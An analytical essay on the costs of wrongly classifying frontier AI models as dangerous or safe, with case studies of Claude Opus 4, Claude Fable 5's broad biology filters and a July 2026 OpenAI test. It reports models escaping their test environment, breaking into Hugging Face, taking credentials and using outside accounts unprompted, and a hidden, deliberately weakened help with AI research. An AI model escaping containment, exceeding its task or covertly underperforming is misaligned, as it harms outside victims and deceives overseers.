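# Who bears the cost of false negatives and false positives in AI capability classification

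## Capability designations and the two ways they can be wrong

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They look above all for the ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, to carry out cyberattacks, or to speed up AI research. They use the results to decide whether to treat a model as dangerous. If they do, they add stronger safeguards, which keep some users from getting all the help the model could have given them. If they don't, they release the model under ordinary protections.

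The company can wrongly judge whether a model has a dangerous capability in two ways. If it misses one that exists (a false negative), most of the harm falls on members of the public who had no part in the decision. If it reports one that doesn't exist (a false positive), the company loses revenue and its customers lose a useful tool. The company therefore feels the effects of false positives much more directly than those of false negatives.

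### How a developer reaches a designation

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy, or a public rule, calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two such levels. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) draws a similar line between a model that significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree produce known weapons and one that can stand in for the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to design new ones. Neither company puts a number on its biological thresholds.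 They use words like "meaningful" and "significantly" instead, so someone has to decide which test scores meet those descriptions.

The tests range from cheap to very expensive. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by an industry body, describes the usual progression. A developer can begin by comparing the new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, there is little reason to test further. If it scores higher, testers look for bottlenecks, which are skills that most would-be attackers are stopped by lacking, such as laboratory technique, and check whether the model supplies them. The most demanding method simulates a long stretch of the threat. Testers recruit novices, give some of them the model, and measure how much more often those people succeed, a difference known as "uplift".

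Under OpenAI's process, every covered model goes through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study by outside experts or in a laboratory. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the committee's recommendation. The decision to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold is a designation. It depends on the scores, the quality of the tests and anything else the committee thinks relevant, so two careful committees could disagree about the same evidence.

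A designation affects when a model can be released and what safeguards it needs. OpenAI's policy forbids releasing a "High" model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, which can delay release. At the "Critical" level, the policy requires safeguards even during development. Anthropic's safeguards for biological and chemical risk include automated filters on users' questions and the model's answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around those filters, and controls against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run it without safeguards. Anthropic also exempts some vetted users from the filters, an arrangement known as trusted access.

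### Missed capability and over-designation

Setting the developer's decision against the facts about the model gives four outcomes.

| | The model has the dangerous capability | The model lacks the dangerous capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The developer designates it** | Correct designation: stronger safeguards on a model that needs them | Over-designation (false positive): safeguards, restricted access or delay for a model that doesn't need them |
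| **The developer does not designate it** | Missed capability (false negative): a dangerous model goes out under ordinary protections | Correct non-designation: ordinary protections are enough |

The table sorts decisions by whether they were correct, not by whether harm followed. A missed capability leads to disaster only if somebody tries to exploit it, obtains the materials and succeeds. Harm can still follow a correct designation if the safeguards fail.

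OpenAI writes that it wants tests with high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous models that the tests flag. With a fixed set of tests, a developer can usually improve one only by reducing the other. If it lowers the score at which it designates a model, it will miss fewer dangerous models but flag more harmless ones. It needs better evidence to improve both.

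Some weaknesses in testing make missed capabilities more likely. Testers have limited time to draw out what a model can do, while users have months, as well as tools built after the tests. OpenAI therefore regards any one-time test as a lower bound on real capability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that Anthropic was probably right to judge that Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, fell short of the expert-level weapons threshold. But the reviewers estimated that on one task, designing RNA sequences, the human participants had received two to ten times the resources given to the model, so the comparison may have understated the model's ability. They also noted that the judgement relied on perhaps fewer than ten human experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons.

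Written tests can have the opposite effect, making a model seem more dangerous than it is. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The score is alarming, but it doesn't show whether a beginner would get any further in the lab with o3 than without it.

### Designations, request classifiers and government orders

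People use "false positive" for mistakes in three different decisions, and complaints about one often get filed against another.

A designation applies to a whole model, while a request classifier is a smaller automated system that checks individual exchanges with the model and blocks the ones that look dangerous. The classifier makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless question and a false negative when it lets a dangerous one through. If it blocks a vaccine researcher's legitimate question on a correctly designated model, that is a classifier error rather than an over-designation, and the remedy is to retrain the classifier. Some errors of this kind will persist because skilled attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, as Anthropic noted in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Over-designation does harm even when the classifier blocks exactly the topics its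 designers chose. Users lose those answers without anyone becoming safer, because the model could not have helped an attacker anyway.

When a government decides whether to restrict a model, it makes a separate judgment about whether people should have access to the model with its current safeguards. Officials make a false positive when they withdraw a model that its safeguards had already made acceptably safe, even if the developer was right to designate it. They make a false negative when they leave an unacceptably dangerous model on the market. The US export-control order of June 2026, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily, was a judgment of this kind, so whether Anthropic had designated those models correctly does not by itself settle whether the order was right.

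### Claude Opus 4 and the grey zone

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is the best-documented case of a difficult designation. It was the first model the company placed under "AI Safety Level 3", its stricter set of protections. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

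Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had this ability. It wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard. That was enough under its policy, which applies the higher protections when a model reaches a threshold and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it, so the burden of proof was on showing safety. Anthropic added that it would keep testing and might later remove the protections.

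Three things had changed since the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had judged sufficiently far below the line. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the stand-in tasks for weapons work. Some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. There was also a small controlled trial, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) explains that some had only basic internet resources, others also had Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic left Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved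 more modestly, under the ordinary protections.

This is decent evidence about planning but weak evidence about weapons. The groups were tiny, and a good written plan doesn't show that someone could produce a working culture. The company's only laboratory evidence at that point was a 2024 pilot with eight participants and fairly basic procedures, which found no sign of uplift from an earlier version of Claude.

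Nine months later the question was still open. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy on 24 February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, and it called those results ambiguous too.

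That trial is almost certainly *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published six days earlier. Anthropic had said in September 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study with the non-profit Sentinel Bio through the Frontier Model Forum, and the Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded this trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups for eight weeks of laboratory work. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked without human guidance on tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

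Only four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference well within chance. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model raises the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

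The headline result does not show that the models are safe. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial lost most of its statistical power. If the models had truly doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The estimate is compatible with no help at all and with more than a doubling. It also covers a mixture of models from three companies, used by novices with four hours of training, so it is weak evidence about Opus 4 in particular or about a determined user with more practice.

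Opus 4 in this period was in a grey zone, where the evidence can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Sample size is part of the reason, but even a trial large enough to pin the effect at exactly 1.4-fold would not settle whether that counts as "significant" help, because the threshold gives no figure and, as Hong and colleagues point out, the field has no agreed standard for meaningful uplift. The trial also lagged behind model releases. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out while it was still running, and by the time the paper appeared Anthropic's most capable public model was Opus 4.6.

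### Wrong in hindsight and unreasonable at the time

Saying that Opus 4 was over-designated could mean either that the designation was factually wrong, because the model lacks the capability, or that it was unreasonable, because the evidence available when the developer decided did not justify it. A designation can be factually wrong but still reasonable. Suppose a developer designates every model that it thinks has more than a 10% chance of being dangerous, and it estimates the chance at 20% for each of a series of models. If those estimates are sound, about four in five of the designations will prove factually wrong, though all of them were reasonable. Conversely, a developer that skips testing and releases a model that happens to be harmless has made no factual error, but it has behaved recklessly.

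Whether the Opus 4 designation was correct remains unresolved. The trial's modest estimate slightly suggests over-designation but doesn't establish it, and two later Anthropic publications don't settle the question. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), quoted by the radio station WDBO, Anthropic wrote that models such as Opus 4 had been "well below the threshold" for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but the 2025 designation concerned novices. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". That rating takes the safeguards into account, so the risk could be low even if the designation was correct.

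It is easier to judge whether the decision was reasonable, because the laboratory trial began on 26 June 2025, a month after the release, and so has no bearing on it. In May, Anthropic had a marked jump on its own tests, worried outside testers, a small planning trial that suggested danger, and a laboratory pilot too small to be reassuring. Under a policy that puts the burden of proof on showing safety, designating the model was a sound reading of that evidence. A developer whose policy required proof of danger could have left Opus 4 undesignated on the same evidence and been just as consistent.

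The more serious objection is to the rule of designating whatever a company cannot clear. Once new models all pass the quick tests, the company will keep designating them, whether or not any of them could really help a novice build a weapon. By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was treating several of its models as over the novice threshold and had shifted its testing to the expert threshold.

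## Who pays when a dangerous capability is missed

Economists call the harm that a missed capability does to outsiders an externality.

### What counts as an externality

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose a developer releases a model without detecting its hacking ability, and a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital has no contract with the developer and had no say in the release, so its loss is an externality.

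Suppose the developer then takes the model offline for a week, and a software firm that built its product on the model loses business. That loss is as real as the hospital's, but the firm chose its supplier and could have bargained for a lower price or guaranteed availability. Customers can only bargain over risks they know about, though. If a customer doesn't know that a model might be withdrawn, the loss from its withdrawal influences the developer about as little as the hospital's does.

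The developer's own losses, such as repairs and missed sales, are also costs to society. They aren't externalities, because the developer already has every reason to avoid them.

Payments can move a cost from one group to another. A developer that expects to compensate the hospital in full will treat the hospital's loss as its own when making decisions before release. A fine can have a similar effect, but the money goes to a government and the hospital still bears its loss. A payment the developer didn't expect comes too late to change the decision that caused the harm, but it may change the next one.

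### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were looking for the answers to their test, and no one had told them to attack the company.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the activity to its own models four days later and disclosed this on 21 July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that the models had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They had also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found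 no sign of tampering with the public models on its site or the software it distributes.

Hugging Face was the main victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding the affected machines, replacing credentials and hiring outside forensic specialists. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens, a small chore that OpenAI's test had created for each of them. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so it had to run an open Chinese model on its own machines.

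Other companies had smaller losses. OpenAI (2026) found that its models had used accounts on four other online services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. The models also found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI reported to the vendor. Other users of that software benefit from the repairs, although a controlled test could have produced the same benefit without a break-in.

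The direct victim in this incident was a company. After a biological attack, the victims would be the people who fell ill and their families, while other companies would lose staff and customers. Governments would pay for much of the medical care and emergency response. The Hugging Face incident placed a far smaller burden on the public, mainly officials' time, because the company reported the break-in to law enforcement and several authorities then made their own inquiries.

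Missing a dangerous capability can also harm the rest of the AI industry, through new rules and public distrust. On 23 July two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require all large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They cited the break-in as an example, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft was dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything. The incident therefore strengthened the case for the bill but did not prompt it.

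The backlash may also have helped companies that make open models. The chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance that month to argue that defenders need open models they can run themselves, and Hugging Face's experience with the blocked requests supported that argument.

OpenAI's customers, by contrast, lost very little. The company reported no effect on their data or on how its products worked. Almost all of the harm outside OpenAI was to organisations that had no contract with it covering the risk.

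### What the incident cost OpenAI

OpenAI itself bore a substantial burden. Straight after the incident, it paused many research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models, and it put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

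OpenAI also attributed the slowdown to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The company did not separate the effects of the two causes, but some of the new safeguards would probably have been necessary for Astra even without the break-in.

Lost trust is harder to measure. In late July, Fortune (2026) described security researchers and executives pressing OpenAI hard to explain what had happened. That pressure probably took up managers' time, but it isn't the same as customers leaving.

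The inquiries began within weeks. In August a group of US states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests until it showed that it could run them safely. Alabama then subpoenaed the company on 24 August to find out whether it had broken consumer protection law, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. It accused the company of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", a legal version of the economists' complaint (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group asked for a court order restricting OpenAI's conduct, so winning would not by itself compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit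 asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

The European Commission may impose the largest penalty. It sent questions to OpenAI in October, and has also questioned Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised that report and noted that fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. For a company with sales of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion. But the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, so a fine is still fairly distant. The Commission has also been looking into an earlier case from May, in which OpenAI's agents allegedly took control of a German website, according to *EU launches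 investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

OpenAI seems to have borne less of the cost to Hugging Face. It helped with the forensic work and gave Hugging Face trusted access to its models for cyber defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for full records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build defences with. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* in late July. The $100 million was an opening demand for a future project, so it is a poor guide to what the break-in cost.

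The costs return to a developer to very different degrees.

| Who pays first | What they lose | How the cost can return to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victims of misuse | Health, data, money | Compensation, if they can identify the developer and win in court or reach a settlement |
| Other companies | Clean-up, lost business | Compensation, help in kind, or a refusal to deal with the developer |
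| Governments | Emergency response, investigations | Fines, which need not match the public's costs |
| Rival developers | Stricter rules, public distrust | Hardly at all, except through the developer's share of the same burden |
| The developer | Repairs, delay, lost trust, legal fees | It already bears these |

OpenAI may well have lost more from the July incident than Hugging Face did, because a two-week delay to training its newest models is expensive and the damage to Hugging Face was limited. This suggests that a developer can have strong reasons to prevent even modest harm to others. But the incident was unusually easy to attribute to the company responsible, since OpenAI was running the models itself, had the records and came forward within days. A developer's losses also don't grow in proportion to the harm, because it can't lose more than it has, and a pandemic could do thousands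 of times more damage than this break-in.

### Whether OpenAI had missed a capability

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, at the "High" level, so it had not overlooked the models' hacking ability altogether. The dispute is over whether the models belonged at "Critical". Strictly speaking, OpenAI missed a capability only if they had crossed that threshold.

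A model can reach "Critical" for cybersecurity in two ways. It can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A break-in at one company does not show that the models can do the first. The evidence for the second is stronger because the models sustained a long attack that no human directed, but it is debatable whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target in the policy's sense. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have crossed into "Critical".

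OpenAI's rating of Sol doesn't settle the matter either way, because an unreleased research model of similar size did most of the damage.

It matters less that the harm happened during testing, because OpenAI's safeguards for "Critical" models apply during development. The company can therefore miss a "Critical" capability long before any customer uses the model. If "High" was the right rating, OpenAI's failures were that it did not contain the models and had not trained them to stop at the limits of their task.

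*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats dangerous capabilities and misalignment as separate risks. The first concerns what a model can do, and the second concerns whether it behaves as its developers intended. A model can be dangerous because it obeys a criminal, or misaligned but too weak to do much harm. The July models were both capable and misaligned. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had already given good reason to expect this level of ability. If so, the surprise was mainly that the models used it on an outside company.

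The incident therefore looks more like a failure to control a largely known capability than a clear case of a missed one. It is still good evidence about who bears the consequences when a capability is missed, since Hugging Face would have faced the same clean-up in that case.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report only certain severe events that happen outside structured testing, so a repeat of the July break-in might go unreported. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether the Commission has authority over these incidents. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. An exemption for testing makes sense when nothing leaves the laboratory, but makes little sense when a test damages another company's servers.

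### Estimating the damage

The expected damage from a missed capability depends on how many people try to use the model for harm, how much the model raises their chance of success, and how much harm each success causes. Researchers have studied the second factor most directly, at least for biology.

Even there, the evidence is mixed. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so the increase in the success rate depends on how many people could write such a plan without the model. If 10% of the internet group could, the figure implies about 34% with the model, and if 1% could, about 4.5%. That study tested written plans, whereas the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear gain in completing the practical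 work.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one group a year attempts a biological attack, that it has a 1% chance of success without AI, and that success would kill 100,000 people. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, as Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, it would rise to 1.4%, adding 400 expected deaths a year. Across their 95% range, the change would be between 260 fewer expected deaths a year and 1,620 more. With ten attempts a year, these changes in expected deaths would be ten times as large.

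The number of attempts is also hard to establish. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that, between December and August, it had disrupted five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more potent, which scientists also do for legitimate reasons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic cautioned that intent is hard to determine and did not take the cases as a sign of imminent attacks. The number of real attackers could be lower than five, because some of these people may have meant no harm, or higher, because the count leaves out anyone who escaped notice or used another company's model.

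Expert opinion helps show whether AI raises the risk, but not by how much. Bettelheim and Owens also cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. These answers can't be converted into expected deaths or dollars, because an expert who expects the risk to double from a tiny base could give the same answer as one who expects it to rise a hundredfold.

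Cyberattacks require a different calculation because attackers need no laboratory or biological materials and can try again immediately after a failure. Expected damage therefore depends more on the number of attempts and less on a single rare catastrophe. According to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. An estimate based on last year's attacks would therefore probably be too low, unless defenders improve just as quickly.

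### Untraceable harm and unused capabilities

For five days in July, Hugging Face could not identify anyone from whom to recover the cost of the attack. It said in its first disclosure that it did not know which model had powered the attack, or whether the model ran on a company's servers or was one anyone could download. OpenAI's records resolved the question. A criminal running a downloaded model would have had no reason to come forward, and the cost would have stayed with Hugging Face.

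Better records would not always help. In the invented example above, a model raises the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 1.4%. On average, 14 in every 1,000 attempts would succeed, and ten of those would have succeeded without the model. The model is responsible for the other four, or about 29% of the successful attacks, but an investigator might be unable to tell whether a particular attack was one of them. The harm is still an externality because it falls on people other than the developer, even if nobody can prove the cause. But victims would struggle to win compensation in court, and the developer may never learn that its model was involved.

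The other difficult case is when a developer releases a dangerous model and nobody exploits it. The mistake still exposes people to the risk of an attack, even though there is no victim to compensate.

A developer that misses a dangerous capability exposes other people to risk even if no attack follows. Suppose the missed capability creates a 5% chance each year of an attack that would do $10 billion of damage to outsiders. Their expected loss is $500 million a year, even though in 19 years out of 20 they lose nothing. Most people judge drunk driving by the risk it creates for others, even when the driver gets home safely.

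A year without an attack is also weak evidence that the model was safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has this dangerous capability. Even if it does, there is a 95% chance of no attack that year. A year without an attack should therefore lower the developer's estimate only to about 19%.

In practice a company may relax much more than that. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet without permission, and the company now accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It fixed the immediate problems in early July and resumed testing within days. The long pauses came only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

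## Who pays when a model is treated as more dangerous than it is

A developer that designates a harmless model as dangerous bears much of the loss itself and can see it in its accounts. But customers also get worse answers, security teams lose a tool, and patients may wait longer for a treatment because filters slowed the research behind it. Those patients have no more say in the designation than a hospital has in the release of a model that a criminal uses to attack it. Over-designation therefore creates externalities too, though they are harder to see than a break-in.

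### What the developer loses

Delay is probably the largest cost. Suppose a new model would earn its developer an extra $50 million a week until a rival catches up 20 weeks from now, or $1 billion in all. If the developer delays the release by four weeks to build safeguards, it loses $200 million for good, because the rival catches up on the same date either way.

Safeguards also cost money to run. The best-documented example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers check every request to the model, along with the files, search results and saved memory it reads. Staff have to train those classifiers, retrain them when they err, and pay outsiders to attack them. Anthropic reported more than 1,000 hours of such attacks on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers alone.

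Some safeguards put customers off even when they block nothing. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, to spot attacks spread over many requests. Companies with strict confidentiality rules had reason to object. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, describes a replacement that the company designed with more than 100 customers and that leaves the data on each customer's own infrastructure.

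The developer can pass a little of the cost on to customers. Anthropic charges for some requests, including biology requests, that its filters stop before the model has written anything, and it charges separately for the substitute model's answer. It says that free refusals would make coordinated attacks on the filters cheaper, and that it bills in the categories where false positives are rarest. The sums are usually trivial. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words), a blocked question of 2,000 tokens costs two cents. A request with half a million tokens of code and documents would cost $5 before any discount.

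### Real losses and transfers

When a developer loses a sale, a rival often gains one. Economists call this a transfer, and society as a whole loses very little. A real loss occurs when useful work doesn't get done, or gets done worse or at greater expense.

Suppose a customer pays $1 million a year for a model that is worth $1.5 million to it. Serving the customer costs the developer $400,000, so the developer makes $600,000 and the customer gains $500,000. The developer then classifies the model as more dangerous than it is, and the customer can no longer use it. Assume any rival charges the same price and has the same costs.

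| What the customer does | Developer | Rival | Customer | Society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves to an equally good rival | −$600,000 | +$600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Moves to a rival worth $1.3 million to it | −$600,000 | +$600,000 | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Goes without | −$600,000 | $0 | −$500,000 | −$1,100,000 |

The developer loses the same amount in every row, while society's loss ranges from nothing (apart from the nuisance of switching) to $1.1 million. A developer's lost revenue is therefore a poor measure of what its caution costs everyone else. Part of the $200 million lost to delay in the earlier example is also a transfer to rivals, since some customers will use a rival's model for those four weeks and find that it suits them just as well.

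Fallback, in which the developer sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, limits both kinds of loss. The developer keeps the customer, and the customer loses only the difference between the two models on that request. That loss shrinks as the weaker model improves. The difference was large on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, where Anthropic reported 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.0% for Opus 5, the model that answers Fable 5.1's flagged biology questions. It was small in a later test of designing proteins that bind to a target. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

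### Claude Fable 5 and the blocked biology questions

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went only to vetted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice.

In biology the filter was extremely broad. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but at the launch it wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough. It was worried about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real laboratory science. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies, and it beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. Anthropic conceded that shell assembly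 is the simplest viral trait to predict, so the result suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model could help design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic knew that it was blocking harmless questions. Its August account of the launch describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely benign. The company had considered holding the model back until the filter was more precise, and estimated that this would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. Choosing the broad filter protected Anthropic's launch date and spared programmers and office workers a delay, but it left biologists with most of the burden.

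Users complained quickly. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported that the over-blocking became a running joke, with one observer quipping that Fable 5 wouldn't explain where babies come from. Some users had sessions stop in the middle of a task, which is worse than getting a substitute answer. This can happen to software built on Fable 5, because developers who connect to the model directly get no substitute answer unless they set one up.

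These are anecdotes, but Anthropic's own figure doesn't show how many biology questions the filter caught. Anthropic stated at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, a rate that counts sessions rather than requests and combines every topic the filters cover. It also doesn't show which users are affected. If biologists account for 2% of sessions and every one of theirs falls back, while nobody else's does, the overall rate is only 2% even though biologists have lost access to the model entirely.

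On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Staff had rewritten the rules that define what it should catch, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and textbook biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

Anthropic later described the 85% a little differently, as the drop in how often the filter fires on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the original description is right, and the new filter still catches nearly everything harmful that the old one did, then roughly 85 of every 100 early biology fallbacks were on questions Anthropic has since decided are safe to answer. The later description is less informative because it leaves out the professional questions the filter still blocks.

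Those include virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic continued to advise against using Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development. When it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions on 27 August, it said biologists and chemists would still be limited to its Opus models. It later loosened the cybersecurity filters with Fable 5.1, allowing users to look for software flaws but not to build attacks on them, and reported about 60% fewer interruptions per session in its coding tool.

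### The hidden limit on AI research

Fable 5 also had a restriction that users couldn't see. Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page system card, its report on the model's safety tests, that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with some advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the restriction "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that it strengthened the case that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Anthropic apologised a day after the launch and told Fortune that it would make the restriction visible, Goldman reported. It now lists the restriction openly, for a narrow set of tasks that includes designing AI chips.

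A hidden restriction does more damage per request than a visible one, because someone who doesn't know an answer was weakened may spend days building on it. Someone who sees a block can try another model, so much of the loss is a transfer from one provider to another. The harm also spreads beyond the 0.03%, because every researcher in the field has to wonder whether a poor answer was a mistake or a deliberate restriction. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease could lose help with both the biology and the AI in their work.

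### Coarse filters on a dangerous model

Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", and judged in its system card that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers (Anthropic). If Anthropic is right, the designation was correct, and the blocked health questions were errors by a request classifier rather than a result of over-designation.

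In August, Anthropic removed most of the biology fallbacks without changing its view of the model's abilities, which fits this explanation. If over-designation had been the cause, Anthropic would have needed to conclude that the model was harmless and switch off the extra protections. The remaining restrictions on virology and drug design are harder to classify. They are a consequence of a correct designation if Fable 5 could help an attacker with that work, and needless if it couldn't. The assessment is Anthropic's own. The company also judged, with less confidence than for earlier models, that Fable 5 fell short of its higher threshold for designing new weapons. The case for blocking professional biology depends heavily on how much help a model just below that threshold can give.

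A broad filter can be sensible even when nearly everything it blocks is harmless. Suppose users send a million biology questions, ten of them from someone planning an attack. A narrow filter blocks 50,000 harmless questions and misses two dangerous ones. A broad filter blocks 900,000 harmless questions and misses only one dangerous question. The broad filter stops one more dangerous question but causes 850,000 more fallbacks. If each fallback costs the user 50 cents' worth of quality, the total cost is $425,000. If answering the dangerous question would have added even a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster, blocking it avoids an expected loss of $1 million, which is more than the fallbacks cost.

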